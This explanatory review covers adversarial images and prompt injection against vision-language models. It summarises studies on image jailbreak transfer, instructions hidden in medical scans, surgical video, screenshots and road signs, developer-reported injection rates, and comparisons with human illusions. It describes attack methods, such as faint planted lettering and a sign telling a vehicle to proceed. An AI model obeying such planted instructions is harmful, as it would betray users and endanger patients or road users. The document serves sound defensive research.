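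An attack like the altered panda requires the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights private, so an attacker would have to develop the image on an open model and rely on it transferring to the closed one. Images altered to fool one classifier often fool others, and text jailbreaks developed on open language models have worked on closed ones, so researchers expected image jailbreaks to transfer too.

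Images built to jailbreak one model have mostly failed on others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was built for, and building one that worked on eight models at once took about as much effort as attacking a single model. But the images had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared the same image encoder or language model. Javier Rando and others reported the same failure in 2024 for Chameleon, which learned from images and text together, so the failure isn't limited to language models that were later adapted to take images.

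The exceptions involved nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked one model and tried the image on versions that had started from the same weights but had received extra training data. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were. The other versions' scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model's score reached about 87.5%. When they built an image using eight close relatives of a model, it usually worked on that model almost as well as a direct attack. A company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps the result private is therefore at greater risk, since an attacker can obtain close relatives of that model.

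Earlier findings fit this pattern only roughly. Bailey and colleagues' attack with an exact sentence succeeded 0% of the time on a model it wasn't built for. Qi and colleagues found some transfer. An image built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% in LLaVA. They reported the best of four images for each pair of models, so these figures overstate how well a typical image transfers. It is also easier to make a model continue a toxic passage than to make it give a usable answer to a harmful request, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't count toxic continuations as full transfer of a jailbreak.

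In a follow-up, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* distinguishes changes to the input itself from changes to a model's internal representation of it. Suppose that a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and then computes an output from it:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes the same output as the first for every input but stores its internal vectors in a rotated form. If an attacker changes the input x, both networks make the same mistake. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal vector, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between them. When Q is random, the most effective change for the first network points in a random direction for the second. Its effect on the second network is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help, and is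 typically 1/√H the size of its effect on the first, where H is the length of the vector. With 4,096 numbers, a common length, that is about 1.6%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images behave like changes to internal vectors in adapted models, because each model learns its own projection step between the image encoder and the language model. Their best evidence is that attacks did transfer when they altered the vectors after the projection, so that only the language model mattered. They also attacked 16 adapted models through text alone. Text strings built on two of the models had success rates on others that ranged from zero to 100%.

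The theory is incomplete. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the experiments leave out models trained on images and text together from the start, such as Chameleon. Pixels are also inputs, and pixel changes transfer between classifiers, so the explanation works only if the projection step differs enough between models to stop those changes from transferring.

Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the internal representations of large models become more alike as the models get larger, and they warn that attacks on those representations might then transfer more easily between models. Supporters of grounding want models to learn the same accurate picture of the world, but models that succeeded might also share more of their weaknesses. None of these studies has tested whether they would.

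The failure of image attacks to transfer is also a weak guarantee, because it covers only the methods people have tried. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. Others are still looking for them, as in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026).

The difficulty of transferring altered images between models protects against only some attacks. Bailey and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 whose altered images worked on models they weren't built on, in one case Google's Bard. Those images changed what the models recognized in a picture, and Bailey and colleagues note that the same methods can't simply be extended to hiding an instruction in one. The symbols and riddles that Azulay and colleagues used rely on what the pictures mean, so they could work on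 any model that understands them without being built on a particular one.

### How much an image adds to text attacks

An attacker can usually make the same forbidden request in text or in images, so accepting images makes a model more open to attack only if some image attack works on a request when every available text attack fails. Azulay and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. The table shows the highest success rate that any of their own attacks reached on each model, in text and in images.

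| Model | Best text attack | Best image attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% |

An attacker who could pick the best method for each model would gain little on average from images, except on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That exception is uncertain because the study has no result on that model for text riddles, which were the best text attack on Claude and GPT-5.2.

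Images could still add real risk even though the totals are similar. They would add just over one percentage point if the image attack on Claude worked on the same requests as the text attack plus a few more, and 40.9 points if the two attacks worked on entirely different requests. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth, and finding out would require comparing the attacks request by request. FigStep, an older image attack that puts the harmful request into a picture as written words, succeeded 45.9% of the time on Claude, more than any of the study's own attacks.

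The 2023 experiments gave images a clearer advantage, but the size of it depended on the attacker's goal. These are Bailey and colleagues' best results for images, next to the leading text method of the time, with no limit on how strange the text could look:

| Goal | Altered text | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Get answers to harmful requests | 82% | 92% |
| Make the model output an exact sentence | 13.5% | 100% |
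| Make the model leak the user's words | 0% | 100% |

Text attacks already got harmful answers most of the time, and using the image raised the success rate by ten percentage points. The image made a much larger difference when the attacker needed precise control of the output, where text almost always failed and the image almost always worked. Precise control matters most when a model can send emails or run commands, since one wrong character can make a command fail.

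Image and text attacks are difficult to compare fairly. Bailey and colleagues gave the text attack 32 tokens because LLaVA turned an image into 32 tokens, and Qi and colleagues did the same with MiniGPT-4. This makes the two attacks take up the same space, but real attackers can write prompts as long as they like. Qi and colleagues found their text attack weaker than their image attack overall, and on requests about violence, MiniGPT-4 complied less often with the text attack than with an ordinary picture. They caution that better methods of searching for attack text could narrow the gap.

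*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* compares attacks on images and text, using CLIP to detect hateful memes, each a picture with a caption. The paper's figures don't support its abstract's conclusion that images are consistently the weaker side. The F1 score, which combines the share of hateful memes the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, started at 75.0. The stronger of two attacks lowered it to 62.34 when the researchers altered the pictures and to 62.29 when they altered the text. Under the weaker attack, altering the text again did very slightly more damage. Altering both together lowered the score only to 61.12, so an attacker who had already altered one gained little by altering the other.

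An attacker without access to a model's weights may do better with text than with images. Schaeffer and colleagues' attack images hardly transferred between vision-language models, but Gupta and colleagues, testing models from the same collection, found that their text strings often did.

This comparison assumes that the attacker can type. When someone plants a picture on a web page for another person's assistant to read, the picture may be the only part of the input the attacker controls, and what matters is how products in actual use respond. Misperception has no equivalent in text. Typing a prompt cannot change what a car's camera records at a junction, so any altered road sign that fools a model is a danger that a model without vision would not have faced, though that model could not have read the sign either.

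## Instructions hidden in images: reports from deployed systems

A picture on a web page can carry a prompt injection, such as a sentence telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's contacts. An assistant that reads the sentence correctly and obeys it has made the mistake of treating text on a web page as an instruction from the user. A better vision encoder might have caught the altered traffic light that fooled PaliGemma 2, but it wouldn't correct this mistake. It could make the problem worse, because the model could then read smaller and fainter text.

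OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its 2026 definition of prompt injection covers images, audio and video as well as typed input, retrieved documents and a model's stored memory, according to Eric (2026) in *多模態注入* ("Multimodal Injection"), a post on a Taiwanese technology site.

A model can read an instruction without following it. Eric asked the open model Gemma 4 to summarise a poster, and in all 20 runs it correctly repeated a code printed there. Ten of the posters also carried a planted instruction, and in five other runs the same instruction came as text. The model never obeyed it. The test covered only one model and one instruction, and Eric notes that the model may not have read the faintest lettering.

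### Cancer scans and surgical video

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, ran 594 attacks on four commercial models. They used scans, photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, and planted an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the instruction and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which missed the fewest cancers in both conditions, went from 17% to 57%. The rates with the instruction are averages across attacks that placed it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

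The researchers also tried lettering that was almost the same shade as its background. This worked about as well as clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers with the faint text, compared with 69% with the clear text. If Claude couldn't make out the faint words, its poorer vision protected it. The numbers are small, though, and 14% is well below the 35% it missed with no instruction at all.

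No patient was at risk, because Clusmann and colleagues ran only simulations with anonymised images. A real attacker would have to alter a scan or a prompt before it reached the model, for example while an outside clinic was sending the scan to a hospital. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Two of the same researchers worked on a newer study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 100 clips and asked the models, for instance, whether a sponge was still inside the patient. The planted text was a false report that there was no sponge, made to look like the output of a detection system, rather than a command. The researchers also put similar false statements into the typed question, so the two kinds of attack can be compared,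 which most reports of image attacks don't allow. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Model | No false report | False report in the question | False report throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Instructions did about the same damage in text as in images. Their wording differed somewhat between the two, so small differences in the table mean little. Accepting video still matters for security, because someone who can tamper with the video feed may be unable to edit the surgeon's question.

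Perception can help a model detect a false report overlaid on a video, because the footage contains evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses sometimes included a warning that the overlay didn't match the clip. Perception can't help in this way with a command to forward someone's contacts, because nothing in a picture can contradict it.

Zhang and colleagues think these attacks corrupt perception itself. They had the models judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. When the image had a false overlay, GPT-o4-mini-high judged the quantity correctly only 33% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the four features stayed between 73% and 90%. The researchers suggest that stronger visual grounding may make models partly resistant.

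That is possible, but a model that has already accepted the false report may describe the blood to match it. Its written reasoning can't show which came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have resisted better for reasons unrelated to vision. Even so, this is the best evidence in the injection literature that grounding helps, and it applies to lies about what is in the picture.

### A browser and coding assistants

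In October 2025, the browser company Brave reported an attack on a rival product, Perplexity's Comet. Comet's assistant lets people take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe putting barely visible instructions in an image on a page. When a user took a screenshot, Comet read the instructions and followed them using its browser tools.

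This demonstration shows that the attack worked in a product people could use, but Brave reported no victims and no success rate. Brave told Perplexity about the problem on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. Brave had a commercial interest in the result, although its basic complaint about Comet has some outside support. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a commentary on Brave's earlier research, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described how Comet gave its model part of a web page without separating it from the user's instructions.

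*Agentic Browser Security*, an earlier report by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser through the ordinary text of a page, so an attacker didn't need an image. But if Perplexity had filtered only the text of web pages, instructions hidden in a screenshot would have bypassed the filter.

Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether Comet's language model received the hidden words as an image, because Comet's code isn't public. They thought a separate text-recognition program might have extracted the words from the image first, in which case the model received an ordinary text injection. They also found that visible text on a web page could hijack Fellou, another AI browser, when the user had only asked it to go to that page.

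The report on coding assistants is weaker evidence. It is a press release from DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products. DeepKeep claimed to have hidden instructions in images stored with publicly available code. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full access to the website. DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable and said it had told OpenAI and Anthropic. The release mentions no victims.

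DeepKeep claims that the models would have flagged and refused the same kind of attack in text. If so, the images bypassed a defence that worked on text. But the release gives no success rates for image or text attacks, only a remark that they varied across models. IT-Online repeated the release almost word for word, so its article isn't independent confirmation. DeepKeep also said that the attack had received "minimal academic attention", which is hard to reconcile with the studies of scans, surgery and road signs.

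Azulay and colleagues' jailbreak experiments make the claim plausible but don't confirm it. Some models refused a request in text but complied when it came in pictures, while others did the reverse.

### Signs that a machine should sometimes obey

A browser could ignore every instruction it finds in an image and still work almost as well, but a self-driving car has to obey stop signs and the signs road workers hold up.

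Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) report a laboratory test in *CHAI*, with no people present, in which one small robotic vehicle was placed in front of another, so that the second should stop. They attached a printed sign to the first vehicle telling the second to proceed. GPT-4o, which chose the driving commands, wrongly told the second vehicle to go 4.3% of the time without the sign, 87.8% with it attached, and 92.5% when it stood to one side. The sign had less effect on the open model InternVL, whose error rate was 17.4% without the sign, 54.3% with it attached, and 42.1% when it stood to one side.

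GPT-4o's explanation shows that it detected the other vehicle and read the sign correctly, so the error was not in perception. The explanation also mentioned the danger of a collision, but concluded that the sign meant it was safe to move forward.

In simulated tests, signs designed on one set of images also worked better on new images with GPT-4o than with InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition. That explanation is a guess, since it rests on only two models, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if better perception made models safer. In one driving scene, a readable sign had no effect on GPT-4o until the researchers changed its colours, keeping the wording the same. The researchers found effective wording and colours by querying the model repeatedly, and they assumed that an attacker would know the developer's instructions to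 the model. An attacker who wrote a sign by hand without this preparation would probably do worse.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the underlying problem "trust boundary confusion". A sign telling a car to turn right may direct it around a roadblock, point to a car park it doesn't need, or send it over a cliff. The words are the same in all three cases, so reading them more accurately doesn't help the car decide whether to obey.

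Researchers tested seven models on planning tasks for image editing and household robots, with helpful or misleading text in the pictures. Most of the models detected the text more than 80% of the time. GPT-5 read the text well but almost never used it, even when it was a useful warning. The researchers then added a separate step that looked for written instructions in the scene. The table shows how often plans from four of the models followed each kind of text.

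| Model | Misleading text | Misleading, with reading step | Helpful text | Helpful, with reading step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 2.4% | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 36.0% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 29.1% | 9.3% | 28.3% |

The extra reading step made all four models follow more helpful text, but three of them also followed more misleading text. Gemini followed helpful text about seven percentage points more often and misleading text 30 points more often. GPT-4o followed more helpful text and less misleading text, so better reading doesn't always make a model easier to mislead. The step may also have drawn the models' attention to the text as well as helping them see it. The models' main weakness was in judging which text to follow. When Chang and colleagues added a step for that judgment, these four models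 followed misleading text at most 3.3% of the time and helpful text at least 97% of the time.

### The rates that developers report

Some developers now publish their own injection rates in system cards, which report a model's test results at its release. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed rates. One test covers browser use, where malicious instructions appear in screenshots or page text. Another covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. The rates below are the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

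| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, strongest safeguards | Screen control, no safeguards | Screen control, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

The browser safeguards scan incoming content for planted instructions and block dangerous outgoing actions. The screen-control safeguards only scan, and they helped much less. For Opus 4.8, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but attackers still succeeded at least once in eight of 14 scenarios with the safeguards, compared with seven without them.

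All four models can read a web page, so vision is unlikely to explain why about 30 times as many browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. But Anthropic doesn't separate attacks in screenshots from attacks in page text, so these figures don't show how much risk the images add.

The browser test recorded no successes in 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios, but the true rate could still be around one in 430. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.23%. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests because attempts within a scenario resemble one another. On the other hand, the attackers could practise on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do.

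Attackers who can keep trying succeed much more often than a single-attempt rate suggests. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a coding test. The two settings differ in much more than whether the model sees an image, so these results don't establish that screens are more dangerous than text.

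OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. This is an average across third-party content in general, not a rate for images. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker, which taught the model to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. This explanation doesn't involve better perception. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

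These tests, which companies ran on their own products, measure what happens when a model encounters an attack, but not how often attackers plant one. Zhang and colleagues say there is little evidence about how common such attacks are in practice. Even a low success rate could mean many victims, because an attacker can put one image on a popular page that thousands of assistants will read.

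## Illusions and adversarial images in people and models

When a few altered pixels change what a model reports, a person looking at the same picture usually notices nothing worse than some noise. This is part of the appeal of grounding. People have spent their lives seeing, hearing and handling things, and they seem much harder to fool. But people also fall for illusions, which gives critics of grounding an argument of their own:

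1. People's words and beliefs are tied to the world through several senses and through action.
2. Illusions fool people anyway, in ways that researchers can predict.
3. Perceptual grounding therefore doesn't make a system immune to misleading inputs.

A single good illusion is enough to show that perceptual grounding doesn't make people immune to being fooled, but it rules out only immunity. Someone who misjudges the relative lengths of two lines on a page may still be far harder to fool than a model. For safety, it matters more how large people's errors are, whether the same inputs mislead people and models, and whether people find out that they were wrong.

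### Illusions as a side effect of useful perception

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of the same grey look different because one seems to lie in a shadow. The visual system corrects for the shadow, which would be right if the chessboard were real.

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes illusions as by-products of assumptions that normally help people interpret ambiguous scenes. Some of the distortions are also useful. For example, people see exaggerated contrast where a light area meets a dark one, which helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues.

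If this is right, some illusions come from adapting to a world full of shadows and distance, so illusions aren't a sign that people lack grounding. More experience of that world wouldn't necessarily remove them. Any system that relies on assumptions about what it sees will make mistakes when someone makes a picture that violates those assumptions.

### When a second sense misleads and when it corrects

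A second sense can create errors, although supporters of grounding often hope it will catch those of the first. In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald showed this by dubbing a voice saying "ba" over a film of a face saying "ga". Most adults who watched the film heard "da", while people who only listened heard "ba" correctly. Both recordings were genuine, but together they made people hear a syllable that was in neither, and the illusion works even on people who know about it.

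Combining sight and sound usually helps perception. In 1954, Sumby and Pollack found that people understood more words through loud noise when they could see the speaker's face, because the lips gave them information that the noise had masked.

A common model of how people combine two senses explains both the help and the harm. Suppose that hearing gives an estimate a with variance A, and sight gives an estimate v with variance V. The variance measures how unreliable each sense is. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

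estimate = (a/A + v/V) / (1/A + 1/V)

A ventriloquist's voice might come from 10 degrees to the right of the dummy. If hearing has a variance of 9 and sight a variance of 1, weighting each sense by the inverse of its variance puts the estimated source at (10/9 + 0/1) / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1 degree from the dummy's moving mouth. If thick smoke raises the variance of sight to 81, the estimate moves to 9 degrees, close to the true source.

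This weighting protects people when they can tell that one sense is noisy, but not when a clear signal is misleading. Ventriloquists produce such signals, and attackers want to. A second modality is more useful against deception if the system notices and investigates conflicts between the two inputs than if it blends them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did something like this when it warned that a false overlay didn't match the surgical video underneath.

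### Altered photographs shown to people

Photographs altered to fool networks allow a closer comparison between people and models than classic illusions, which are drawings designed to fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested such photographs on 38 people. Nobody can calculate an attack from a brain's "weights", so they altered each photograph to fool ten image classifiers at once, hoping the attack would transfer to people. They also gave the classifiers a blurring layer that imitated the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of its view.

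Participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flashes of black-and-white noise, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, more than attacks on models typically use. The changes were visible, but someone with enough time could generally still identify the animal.

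Any visible change might make a photograph harder to recognise, so as a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern changed the photograph by the same amount, but it altered the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images. In another condition, they altered a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog". Both buttons were then wrong, and the researchers recorded which one people chose.

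People made more mistakes with the altered photographs than with the upside-down control. When both answers were wrong, they were more likely than chance to choose the one that the alteration favoured. The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in errors over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points.

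Elsayed and colleagues say their images didn't generally fool people who had unlimited time, and they offer two explanations. People may be more robust when they can keep looking, or they may still be vulnerable, but only to images that nobody yet knows how to make, because attacks designed on classifiers don't match how the brain works when it has more time.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in three further experiments, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In some trials the photograph showed something else. The alterations were much smaller, between 2 and 16 brightness steps. People picked the version that the classifiers favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and larger alterations had more influence.

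Adversarial patterns evidently mean something to people, even when they have unlimited time to look. But participants had little else to base their choice on, because the two versions differed only in their alterations. Choosing which of two photographs of a bottle looks more like a cat is very different from mistaking a bottle for a cat.

### Images that fool hardened networks

Elsayed and colleagues designed their images with ordinary classifiers. Attacks designed against networks hardened by adversarial training affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes chosen with hardened networks could strongly and precisely alter what people said a picture showed, whereas changes chosen with ordinary networks could not. The researchers call these changes "wormholes" because each leads from one category to a very different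 one. They think their method underestimates human vulnerability because the networks only approximate human vision.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether such images explain why networks do so badly on a standard robustness test. The test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as horses and ships, and allows changes of up to 8 brightness steps. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked photographs, a record at the time. Three members of the team then labelled the other 2,629 themselves.

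The human raters averaged about 64% correct. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth rater, and it scored 44%. They judged 727 of the photographs "invalid", meaning too few raters had recognised the original object for its label to still make sense. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

If people had labelled the other 7,371 photographs perfectly, their overall score would have been about 90%. The researchers also estimated how robustness improves with larger networks and more data, and found that it too levels off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. They conclude that a network as robust as a person would still not solve the problem, because some of the attacked photographs no longer match their labels.

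The human estimate is rough because it relies on only three raters from the same team, and nobody checked that people would get all of the other 7,371 photographs right. The photographs were also built to fool the network, so an attack aimed at people might lower their score further.

The conclusion depends partly on what counts as a mistake. If everyone now sees a cat in a photograph that used to show a horse, a model that answers "cat" has arguably made no mistake. When the researchers removed the invalid photographs, the estimate for people rose to 96.46%, while the network's score rose only to 79.49%. Raters could still identify the original object in nearly three-quarters (1,902) of the photographs the network misclassified, so human-like perception would fix most of this network's errors, though not all.

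### Neurons in a monkey's visual system

People might resist altered images because the neurons that recognise objects respond steadily to small changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this with electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They measured the sensitivity of each of 21 recording sites as:

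sensitivity = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

Here r is the response to an image, x is the original image, δ is a change to x within a size limit, and σ is how much the response typically varies across unaltered images. Dividing by σ puts the responses of neurons and artificial network units on the same scale.

The researchers couldn't calculate the worst change directly, so they built a network that imitated the recording sites and attacked that. They showed the monkey the resulting images, used its responses to improve the network, and repeated this over six days. For the smallest changes, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

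The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two hardened networks. The true gap between the neurons and the hardened networks is probably larger, because the researchers attacked the networks directly but attacked the neurons through an imperfect imitation. With larger changes, the researchers could make a recording site respond more strongly to images from its least preferred category than to unaltered images from its preferred one. The neurons fired about 310 times a second for the altered images, compared with 216 for the unaltered ones. The altered images usually didn't look like the preferred category.

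This is good evidence against the idea that primates are hard to fool because each of their neurons is robust. It doesn't show how easily the monkey itself could be fooled, because the brain doesn't rely on a single neuron to recognise a dog. If a later stage averaged 1,000 neurons, an attack that moved one of them by its full range and left the rest unchanged would shift the average by only 0.1% of that range. An attack that pushed many neurons in the same direction would shift the average more, but Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately.

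### What vision-language models do with illusions

A VLM that says two Müller-Lyer lines look unequal may have processed them much as people do, or it may have recognised a famous illusion and repeated what people write about it. Only the first would suggest grounding, because a model that answers from memory isn't using the picture as evidence.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on figures that resemble famous illusions but aren't illusions. In some, circles that seemed to differ in size really did. Many models still described such figures as illusions.

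Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, point out that Ullman tested no people and interpreted the models' open-ended answers alone. They gave models and 52 people the same questions with fixed options, asking which shape was bigger and which looked bigger. They also made controls by removing the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. The table shows how often both answers were right. The lower two rows cover only figures whose genuine version the model got right. The last column uses people's most common answer to each question, which hides individual mistakes.

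| Figure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusion | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake illusion, surrounding shapes removed | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

Judged only on genuine illusions, GPT-4o seems to understand the figures better than people do. But on fake illusions in which the two circles plainly differed in size, it often answered that they were the same size, which suggests that it was repeating a fact about a familiar figure.

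The controls make it less clear that Claude scored zero because it answered from memory. Claude also failed on most of the figures with the surrounding shapes removed, which left little to recognise. It may have had trouble seeing the difference in size, or a habit of answering "the same". GPT-4o improved a great deal on these figures, so memory is a better explanation for its errors.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to test 15 models on 27 illusions. They altered each illusion so that the right answer changed, for example by making two equal circles unequal, and made matching controls without the surrounding cues. A model got credit only if it answered correctly both when asked whether the two things were the same and when asked whether they were different.

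| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Unaltered control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% across classic and altered illusions, although GPT-5 almost never detected the alteration and Haiku detected it half the time. Sun and colleagues divide a model's drop on illusions by its drop on controls. GPT-5 dropped 87.3 points on illusions and 44.3 on controls, a ratio of 1.97, and they conclude that its memory overrode the visual input. The small Qwen model also did badly on altered controls, so its main problem was detecting the difference.

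Telling GPT-5 to ignore what it knew and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered its score on the classic versions by 84. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 could already see the difference. It could also have switched from answering "the same" to answering "different", whatever the picture showed. It is also hard to explain why GPT-5's score on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the researchers made the alterations stronger, since a bigger difference should be easier to see.

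In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the cues so that the illusion favoured the opposite answer, and others omitted them. Sonnet gave the illusion's answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer, but usually gave it when asked which line looked longer, even straight after being told that the lines were equal.

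Sonnet's answers also followed the cues when Watanabe reversed them. With extended thinking, it chose the side predicted by the illusion in 85% of the answers that named a side after it had been told the truth. A model could do this by learning the rule behind the illusion, but not by only remembering the figure's name. People would probably answer similarly, since the lines still look unequal to them, so the answer isn't really a mistake. But Watanabe didn't test people, and the wording ("Even so, which line looks longer?") invited the models to pick a side.

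Both models also still relied on memory. For four figures, including one that seems to move and one that seems to contain a triangle, they gave the answer that fits the illusion at least 90% of the time when shown controls that had no such effect. Watanabe put real differences in size only in drawings without the misleading cues. Sonnet noticed nearly all of those differences, but the study didn't test whether it would notice one in a drawing that looked like a famous illusion, which is where GPT-5 failed.

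### How human and model errors differ

Altered photographs affect models far more than people. The images that raised people's errors by 4 to 9 points over the control succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on the two classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues held out for testing. The comparison isn't fair, because the attack was designed using classifiers that resembled those two but not the human brain.

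The gap may be just as wide for sound, although the best evidence is thin. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of harmless phrases so that models gave harmful answers, and asked six people whether the audio sounded like "How's the weather today?" Every answer was yes, but the question told the listeners what to expect and didn't ask whether they noticed anything else. The least altered recordings scored about 0.70 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, where clean speech scores 1, so people may well have heard some distortion.

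People also differ in how susceptible they are to these effects. Participants in Elsayed and colleagues' study could take part in more than one pairing, such as cats and dogs, which gave 91 sets of answers. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the altered photographs than with the upside-down control, compared with about half expected by chance. The McGurk effect also varies widely, and some people rarely experience it.

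Researchers disagree about how closely people's interpretations of adversarial images match a network's. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could work out how a machine would label such images, including some photographs with small alterations. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak, varied widely across people and images, and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled which images and answers they offered. People can also guess a machine's answer without being fooled themselves, as when someone sees why a machine might call a pattern a baseball but doesn't believe it is one.

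This variety gives people some protection as a group, because an altered sign that confuses one driver may not confuse the next. Cars running the same model all have the same weakness. Models from different developers vary more, as Sun and colleagues found, so a second model might catch some of the first one's errors.

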